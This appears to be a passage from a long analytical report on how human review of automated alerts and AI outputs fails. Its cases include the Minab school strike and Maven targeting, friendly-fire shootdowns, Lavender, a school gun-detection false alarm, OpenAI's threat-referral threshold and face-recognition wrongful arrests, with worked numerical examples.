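Rejecting a system's output without explaining why achieved almost nothing. Explaining the problem usually fixed it, but new problems then became more common, partly because systems kept relying on a correction after the evidence had changed. An evaluation that stops counting errors once the flagged one is gone will therefore overstate the review's success. An analyst who sends back a report on a ship should identify the port call that undermines it, then read the next version in full.

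### How far the results carry over to security

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening missed, because doctors recorded the diagnosis when the women later became ill. Intelligence units have no similar record of the ships they wrongly cleared, so a unit that counts only known mistakes will tend to favour whichever rule dismisses more cases. The findings on time saved apply better to intelligence work, because a unit can measure time without knowing which judgments were correct.

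A trial needs to be much larger when threats are rare. The Swedish trial had about 775 cancers, including those found between screenings, and the margin of error for interval cancers was still wide. At the earlier example's rate of one guilty ship in 10,000, a trial of the same size would include about 11 guilty ships, and it would take nearly eight million ships to include 775. Even if software sorted ships as well as it sorted mammograms, only about one in 840 ships in the highest-scoring group would be guilty, compared with a cancer rate of one in 14 among the highest-scoring women. Reviewers of those ships would probably have the same trouble with rare threats as airport screeners.

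Time matters less than one might expect because some security judgments can wait. A sanctions check, or a report on a ship still days from port, can wait for a second opinion, just as a mammogram can wait for a second radiologist and a meeting about doubtful images. The medical and legal results are a reasonable guide to such cases, but no guide to a missile warning. Reports that an analyst has to check in minutes fall in between. The law students had more time than court staff, and nobody knows whether they would have caught as many of the AI's mistakes in four minutes as they did in ten.

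The biggest obstacle to applying these results to security is that smugglers, unlike tumours, can try to find out what earns a low score. Suppose a port copies the Swedish rule, assigning one inspector to low-scoring shipments and two to the rest, and 85 per cent of smuggled weapons initially fall in the two-inspector group. If smugglers learn to make half of those shipments look ordinary, the share drops to about 43 per cent, and the port's old test results won't reveal the change. Concealment was also a problem in the benefit simulation, where the AI couldn't see what people withheld. Most people who apply for food benefits aren't trying to deceive anyone, but arms smugglers always are, so ordinary searches of unflagged cases are probably worth more in security than in the simulation.

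Ports and airports are good places to test whether handoffs improve results, because staff can open a container or bag and see what is inside the same day. A customs service could randomly assign containers to its old routing rule or a new one, and open a random sample from both groups whatever their scores. It could count drugs and undeclared goods, which are more common than weapons parts, although success with drugs wouldn't prove that the rule works for weapons. It should also decide before the trial what results would make it stop. The Swedish researchers could have stopped their trial if radiologists had found only three cancers per 1,000 women, instead of the usual five. The customs service could similarly set a minimum share of planted packages that inspectors must find. It could then repeat the test after smugglers have had time to adjust.

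## What happened when warnings failed in military operations?

Armed forces can't run a trial like the Swedish one in the middle of a war, so most of what outsiders know about failed warnings comes from inquiries, leaks and survivors. A warning can fail to stop a mistaken attack in four ways: no rule requires a review when the sign of danger appears, nobody who could act on the sign sees it, people see it but bypass it, or it comes too late.

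### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Associated Press reconstructed the morning's events from video, satellite images and interviews in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and school staff called parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when missiles hit at least five buildings in the walled compound that the school shared with a Revolutionary Guard base.

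The number of dead is disputed. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In a July letter to the Pentagon, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children. The Airwars count is the best documented because it identifies victims by name.

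The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump first said he didn't think it was a US strike, but later conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have caused it, as CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

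### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the base, and satellite images from 2013 show both on one site. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The military's authoritative target database, MIDB, still listed the building as part of a naval facility. MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on staff entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

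In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, so the people who chose targets never saw the note. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the 25 senators, wrote that the military kept revalidating the school as a legitimate target. Those reviews may have done harm, since a target that has passed several checks looks safer to strike than an unexamined one.

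Commanders could also have ordered target vetting, in which analysts test the intelligence behind a proposed target. US doctrine makes this step optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered vetting. If nobody did, the trigger was missing, because nothing required commanders to use a check they already had.

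On 7 July CNN reported that commanders had also received direct warnings. According to Common Dreams' account of the report, three sources said senior officers received messages that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the three said commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they didn't want to delay the target lists. Yuan (2026), in a Chinese-language summary for the state news agency Xinhua, adds that the warnings appeared in both the MIDB and MARS databases. The Pentagon was pressing junior officers for targets, and analysts had time to update only those that threatened US forces most directly, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Some of the remaining entries were ten years old.

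It was reasonable to update the information on missile launchers first, but leaving the other targets on the strike list in the meantime was a mistake. Commanders could usually have struck a building a few days later, after someone had looked at a recent photograph. The warnings may also have covered so many Iranian targets that officers stopped noticing them, as airport screeners do with frequent alarms. Either way, commanders bypassed the warnings, which was possible because a warning alone didn't take a target off the list. A true review trigger would have held the strike until someone checked the target.

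### Maven and the pace of the first day

The main US targeting software in the war was the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used image recognition to search drone footage. Google withdrew in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and the data company Palantir replaced it (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Maven now combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how an officer can pick a target, choose the unit and weapon to attack it, and send the order from the same program. In late 2024 the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude, which helped produce and rank target lists. The Pentagon later barred Anthropic, which had refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

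US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Suppose a proper check of one target takes half an hour and an analyst can spend six hours a day on checks:

review time for 1,000 targets = 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours

analysts needed to do it in one day = 500 ÷ 6 ≈ 83

analysts needed over 20 working days = 500 ÷ (6 × 20) ≈ 4

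The half-hour is an assumption, and the full target list was much longer than 1,000. But the senators noted that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. The pace of the first day can explain why nobody caught the error that morning, but it is a poor excuse for not catching it during those weeks.

### Competing explanations

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports for Semafor that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing blame people and old records. They said the base was a "deliberate target", which analysts had selected in advance, probably from a list built up over decades. Maven is mostly used to find unknown or moving targets. People normally review deliberate targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new images. It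 is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison. Officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

US forces have made such mistakes without AI. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) discusses Minab alongside a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the Minab error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible only if someone tells the system to search, because software that reads an outdated database will repeat what it contains. Albergotti's Semafor article also dates from March, before CNN reported the warnings.

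If this explanation is right, the most useful triggers are a limit on the age of data and a hold whenever two databases conflict. Either would have worked at Minab if the analyst's tool was linked to the target database.

Others put more weight on speed and reliance on AI. According to Klare, a preliminary CENTCOM assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Bloomberg's reporting has raised the concern that the military is relying more on AI while the underlying intelligence goes out of date. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that officers have very little time to confirm that each target is legitimate. He added that when software does most of the work of combining intelligence, a small design flaw can become a large problem. But nobody has shown that Maven or Claude first identified the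 school as a target, and the old database entry is enough to explain why it was on a list. Klare himself considers it unclear whether AI played a role.

This explanation is a reason to limit the targets a command releases each day to the number its analysts can check, however many the software proposes. Showing the age of the underlying observation beside each target would also help.

Staffing cuts may also have contributed. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that CENTCOM's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon also cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had been updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped this work. Bryant lost his job in the cuts, ProPublica reports, so he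 isn't neutral, but he also acknowledged that people knew the list was out of date while he still worked there. Targeting staff were scarce even before the cuts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017.

The cuts therefore can't explain how the error entered the database, but they may have removed people who would have found it. They also make it more important to treat no response as a hold, because the only person who can check a no-strike list may have left.

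The three explanations are compatible. The old entry explains why the school was a target, and haste and short staffing explain why it remained one. All the accounts agree that the data was outdated. The evidence that AI made things worse is much weaker, and the Pentagon has most of the records that could settle the question.

### The inquiry and the changes to Maven

The investigating officer submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. On 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

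The military normally assesses a strike in three stages, Cohen reports, and it finished the first two within a week of Minab. Those stages cover basic questions such as whether the weapon hit its target. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant images and intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years. This explanation may be a fair reason to delay judging who was to blame, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the interviews from officers who were still choosing targets in the same war.

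CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to a September Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Planners use more public information and have stricter procedures for refreshing old targets before a strike.

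These changes address the right problem, but nobody has published figures on how many targets Maven has flagged, how many of those flags were correct, or how often commanders overrode them. Maven also can't correct the authoritative database, so if a planner rejects a target but nobody fixes the entry, the same school could appear on the next list. A strike can also go ahead despite a flag unless the target has to be put on hold.

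An example shows why that matters. Suppose 1 per cent of 13,000 targets are really civilian buildings, and the new check catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

civilian buildings flagged = 130 × 0.80 = 104

military targets flagged = 12,870 × 0.05 ≈ 644

share of flags that are right = 104 ÷ 748 ≈ 14%

A commander who found that six flags in seven were wrong would soon be tempted to ignore them. But analysts could examine all 748 in about 374 hours, at half an hour each. That is less than ten hours a day over the 38 days in which US forces struck that many targets, or enough work for two analysts. An automatic hold for buildings would therefore take little staff time. The command would also need random checks of unflagged targets, because the hold would not stop strikes on the 26 civilian buildings that the check missed.

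The real error rates could be much better or worse. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed since then, and judging what a building is used for is a different task from recognising a vehicle. CENTCOM could test the new version by adding known schools and clinics to a practice list. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not in whether a person or a machine decides.

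### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In air defence, crews may have only seconds or minutes to question what a system shows them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, on 23 March. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that the system's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had not prepared them to spot false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path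 changed.

No rule required the crew to seek a second source before firing in self-defence, so nothing triggered a review. But waiting for one could have killed them if the missile had been real. The better time for review was before the war, when engineers could have narrowed the criteria to weapons that Iraq had.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. According to *Army of None* (2018), by former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, batteries had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado was lost. When a false ballistic missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were. Standby had worked as a hold, but the crew lifted it unintentionally by readying the launchers. A usable hold has to let a crew prepare to fire without causing the system to fire.

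The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles during a campaign in which friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged, so even a very low error rate could lead Patriots to shoot down a few friendly aircraft.

### The USS Gettysburg

Twenty-one years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake in the Red Sea. Late on 21 December 2024, it fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the US carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after both crew members had decided to eject, and they survived. The other passed within one or two plane-lengths of a second jet. The Navy's 152-page investigation found that the incident was entirely avoidable, according to Marine Corps Times.

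The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two systems should have shown that some were still flying: Link 16, a network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, and the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 was down that evening from about 6 pm until just after 9 pm, but the crew assumed that both were working. The returning jets appeared as "unknown", and somebody mistook one for an anti-ship missile.

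Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 pm. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, an officer on the carrier group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The delay was dangerous because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet, though it didn't fire at that one. But even an order given after two minutes would have come too late to prevent either launch.

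The earlier equipment failure was the useful warning. People knew about the faults, but no trigger connected them to the decision to fire. The Navy could, for example, require that if either system has failed in the past 12 hours, the carrier must confirm by voice which aircraft are still in the air before the cruiser fires on an "unknown" contact. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked Navy ships more than 200 times, and a real missile would leave no time for a long conversation, so the carrier would need to repeat the list every few minutes while jets were landing. The cruiser's crew would then already have the information when they needed it.

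The Patriot crews had too little information about what they were looking at, while the Gettysburg's crew wrongly thought their information was complete. A confidence score would have done little to help, because the crews needed to know that a source of confirmation was missing.

### Lavender and approval in 20 seconds

People missed or ignored a warning at Minab and in the Red Sea. The Gaza case raises the question of whether officers examined anything at all before giving approval. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

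According to these accounts, the army approved the system's wider use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 per cent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the choice.

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, that is 3,700 people. Checking that a target is male would remove the women among them but almost none of the men. Even if officers had used the 20 seconds to look for errors in the evidence, they would have had about a 6 per cent chance, by Lijo's formula, of finding one that normally takes five minutes to find. The sample was a sensible test of the system, but officers could not use it to identify which names were wrong.

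The Israeli military rejected this description. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said the database is not a list of people its forces may attack, and that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal requirements.

The six officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and which files they opened, would do much to show whether the military is right that each target received a real examination or the officers are right that people bypassed the required review.

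### Early use of Maven in Somalia

All these cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how often AI-assisted targeting goes well, though a comparison over time might. In November 2026 Airwars published Shabibi's analysis of US strikes in Somalia. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it.

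The analysis helps counter confident claims that AI makes strikes more precise, but it can't establish that Maven caused the increase, because the US government changed its rules shortly before the software arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that the annual rate of strikes had tripled since April 2017.

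Any of these changes could have increased the harm. If the number of strikes triples and each one does half as much harm, total harm still rises by half. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without it, under the same rules, but the number of strikes that used its algorithms is classified. It is clearer that the government chose to remove some of the checks on strikes before the software arrived, so some attacks had no trigger for human review.

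Shabibi also describes a strike during the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

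The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone had to decide if its occupants were a threat before the helicopters fired. It is therefore unclear whether there was no trigger for human review or people bypassed one. The commander had little time, with a raid under way 300 metres away, but a rule could at least have required the alert to read "vehicle detected, occupants not identified".

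## What happened in schools, policing and reports of online threats?

Civilian failures are often easier to trace than military ones because schools, companies and police departments leave timelines, letters and court papers that outsiders can read. In Baltimore County, Maryland, these records show that staff dismissed a false alarm but armed police came anyway.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

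On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. Omnilert, a system that searches images from the school's cameras for guns, flagged the object in Allen's hand. The four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 per cent, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

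Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the alert first and passed it on. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the rest of the timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends the alert to the school district for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it. |
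| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The reviewers reached the right answer within about two minutes, 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. According to the students' complaint, eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). The officers handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapons.

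The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds. The state's Inspector General for Education, quoted in the Baltimore Banner, found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the separate text message cancelling the alert.

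Under the district's procedure, only the safety office was supposed to call the police. Principals received alerts for information. But 15 people received this one, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and any of them could have acted on it without seeing the cancellation. Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of missing a cancellation:

chance that at least one of 15 people misses it = 1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%

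chance that at least one of five people misses it = 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Shortening the list could exclude a principal who might recognise a real danger that the safety office has wrongly dismissed. The district now tells administrators to take any concerns directly to senior staff, which preserves this check as long as someone is available to take calls in the evening.

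The district also retrained its administrators. That may help, but the inspector general could not verify that the original training had taken place, because the district had no attendance records. A software change would depend less on people's memories. Once the safety office cancels an alert, the link could open the image with "Cancelled at 7:06, no gun seen" written across it.

The police could also have made a final check. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved. The police department's own liaison had helped to cancel the alert, but the officers driving to the school had not seen the cancellation. A dispatcher could have phoned the safety office while they were on their way. This would not have delayed the response to a real gunman,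 because the officers could have kept driving during the call and turned back at any time before they confronted someone.

The warning had also changed as it was passed on. The safety office received images it could examine, while the precinct received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. As with the report about the Chinese ship, people who received the claim later had less reason to doubt it than those who saw it first.

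Omnilert says its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The software did do this, but the review did not help the four students. The district could test for this failure by sending a false alert, cancelling it, and asking every recipient five minutes later whether it was still active.

Most alerts are cancelled. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police. Matthews notes that the other alerts were not all mistakes, since some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But because so few alerts need the police, an officer who hears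 about one should assume it is unconfirmed until the safety office confirms it.

The inspector general found no racial bias in the software, which detects objects and does not factor in race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, remains unconvinced. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software does not settle that question, because the principal's decision was a separate step.

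### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. One lawsuit says the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

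O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But they did not identify "credible and imminent planning", so the company did not contact the police.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police and that management decided against it. Lawsuits by people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations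 played any part or that the team's head was involved.

No court has settled this dispute, and the right fix depends on which side is correct. If the reviewers thought the case fell below the threshold, the company needed a different threshold. If they wanted to refer the case and someone overruled them, it needed a rule about who may overrule reviewers and a written record of the reasons. OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 would probably show what happened.

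### A threshold that required an imminent attack

In 2025 OpenAI referred users to the police when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026). Imminence is a poor test for someone who may spend months preparing. The school shooting came eight months after the user was flagged, so a careful reviewer could have correctly concluded in June that no attack was imminent, but that would not have shown that the user was safe.

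OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still refers to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But reviewers no longer need a user to have mentioned the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter, and that it would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

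That last claim is easy to make after a shooting. The company could test it better by removing anything that identifies the account, mixing it with several hundred others banned in the same period, and asking reviewers who don't know which user became an attacker to apply the new criteria to them all. The company would learn whether the reviewers would refer this account to the police and how many others they would refer.

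After OpenAI banned the attacker's first account, she opened a second, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public. The ban also removed the company's clearest view of what she was planning. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. When it finds someone it had banned for violent content, a reviewer should see the old and new conversations together, because the return is new evidence.

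### The price of more referrals

With a lower threshold, many more people who will never hurt anyone would be reported to the police. The real numbers are not known, but suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and five of the users will go on to attack someone.

| Rule | Accounts referred to police | Future attackers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 2 |
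| Looser | 2,000 | 4 |

extra referrals for each additional attacker = 1,900 ÷ 2 = 950

extra referrals for each attack prevented, if police can stop one in five = 950 ÷ 0.2 = 4,750

The looser rule is therefore worthwhile if an attack does more than 4,750 times as much harm as a typical referral. Many people would accept the extra referrals to prevent eight deaths if each referral meant that an officer read a file and made a phone call. The referrals are much harder to accept if they send armed officers to a distressed teenager's door, and the events at Kenwood show how a false report can end.

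Some of the harm falls on people who are never referred. Futurism collected angry reactions to OpenAI's disclosure that it may report users to the police. A public defender worried about lawyers who use AI to sort through confidential evidence, and others pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for ChatGPT conversations to have the kind of privacy people have with a therapist. If fear of being reported stops someone from talking about violent thoughts, that makes neither them nor anyone else safer.

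School monitoring software with loose rules can flag harmless writing. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* describes a student whom the software flagged for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. OpenAI's reviewers see the surrounding conversation, so they should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still have to predict what a stranger will do.

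Companies can send reports in large numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. But an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while most writing about violence is lawful and comes from people who are curious, upset or working on a story.

For weaker cases, police could check a report against their records before deciding whether to send armed officers. They could look at whether they know the person, whether there have been earlier calls to the address and whether anyone there owns a gun. The company cannot see these records, which may show that a vague worry is serious or give officers a reason to drop it. The drawback is that, in the example, 1,996 of the 2,000 people in police files would never have attacked anyone.

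It is also unclear who should set the threshold. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who make money from them. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that the province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to change criminal law to hold AI companies accountable. A law that punished only missed threats would give companies a strong reason to refer almost everyone, so any new law would need to define when a referral is required and protect companies that reasonably decide against one.

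### Face recognition and the borrowed witness

Police often begin a face recognition search with a still from a security camera. Software compares it with a database of images, such as driving licence photos or mugshots, and lists the most similar faces. Police departments commonly tell officers that a match is only a lead, which they must check before arresting anyone.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. Facial recognition software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's camera to an old driving licence photograph of Williams. The match report carried a warning that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then showed six photographs to a security contractor for the shop, who had seen the theft only on video and picked Williams.

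The detective's two pieces of evidence, a computer match and an identification by a person, both came from the same footage. That made them closer to one source than two, like the intelligence reports that quoted the same intercept.

An eyewitness who was at the scene is a better check on a facial recognition match, but still not fully independent of the software. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking. The software had suggested Woodruff from security footage, and the victim then chose her photograph from a line-up. The software looks for people who resemble the person in the footage, so a line-up based on its results can include an innocent person who looks unusually like the culprit.

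Large databases make false matches more likely. If the software wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different people's faces, a search of 10 million photographs will return about 100 innocent people. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone the search returns is innocent.

### Can an examiner correct the match?

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates from face recognition software used to detect passport fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners still made many mistakes, but they were about 20 percentage points more accurate, which is a good reason to have specialists do this work.

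A suggested answer also affects people's judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some saw a label indicating that a computer or another person had already judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers wanted before calling a pair a match. A "same person" label made them more willing to accept both true and false matches, and the effect was the same whether the label came from a computer or a person. The labels did not make volunteers any worse overall at telling matching pairs from different ones.

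The volunteers were not police examiners, and their answers could not send anyone to jail. But the result is another reason to have people judge first, with the suspect's photograph mixed in among similar faces, although the still they examine would be just as blurred.

### Rules about independent evidence

In June 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Williams and agreed to stricter rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. This safeguard is stronger than the EU AI Act's two-person check, which both people can carry out using a single photograph.

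The available evidence on whether police follow such rules is discouraging. For *Arrested by AI* (2025), the Washington Post examined 23 US police departments with detailed records of their searches. It found that 15 had arrested people the software identified despite having no independent evidence connecting them to the crime, often against their own policies. The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests across the country. In most cases, basic police work such as checking an alibi would probably have cleared the suspect.

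The 23 departments may not be typical, since many others keep no detailed records or would not release them. Their failures still suggest that telling officers a match is "only a lead" is too vague, in the same way as "escalate if uncertain". A usable trigger would block the request for an arrest warrant until the detective had listed at least one piece of evidence that did not come from the image or the match, such as a fingerprint, phone location data or a receipt. A prosecutor or judge could check that list in a few minutes.

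### Would another reviewer have helped?

Adding another reviewer would probably not have prevented any of these failures. At Kenwood, three people had already agreed there was no gun, and a fourth opinion would not have reached the principal's phone. About a dozen people at OpenAI discussed one account, and if they were looking for an imminent plan, a few more would probably have reached the same decision. Williams's case already had an additional reviewer, the contractor.

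| Case | Where the handoff broke | A check that could have exposed the weakness beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood High School | The message: the cancellation did not reach the principal or the officers | A drill with a planted alert and a cancellation |
| Tumbler Ridge | The threshold: the standard required signs of an imminent attack | A review of past attacks to see how early the warning signs appeared |
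| Robert Williams | The independence of the check: the match and the identification came from the same video | An audit of where each piece of evidence came from |

The classification of Tumbler Ridge is the least certain, because it depends on OpenAI's account of what its reviewers decided. If people overruled the reviewers, as the lawsuits allege, that decision mattered more than the threshold.

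Like the military cases, these cases can't show how often handoffs fail. Baltimore County's school district says that Omnilert has captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, but its statement gives no details. A user whom the police visit in time may never make the news, and a correct face recognition match usually leads to an ordinary arrest. Many failures go unnoticed too. A student hurt in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 has sued Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's pistol. If the allegation is true, the miss came to light only because of the shooting.

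Outsiders would need figures that only the organisations hold to estimate failure rates. School districts could publish how many cancelled alerts still led to a police response, and OpenAI could publish how many users it refers for threats of violence and what the police find. Police departments could report how many face recognition searches lead to an arrest, and how often prosecutors then drop the charges.
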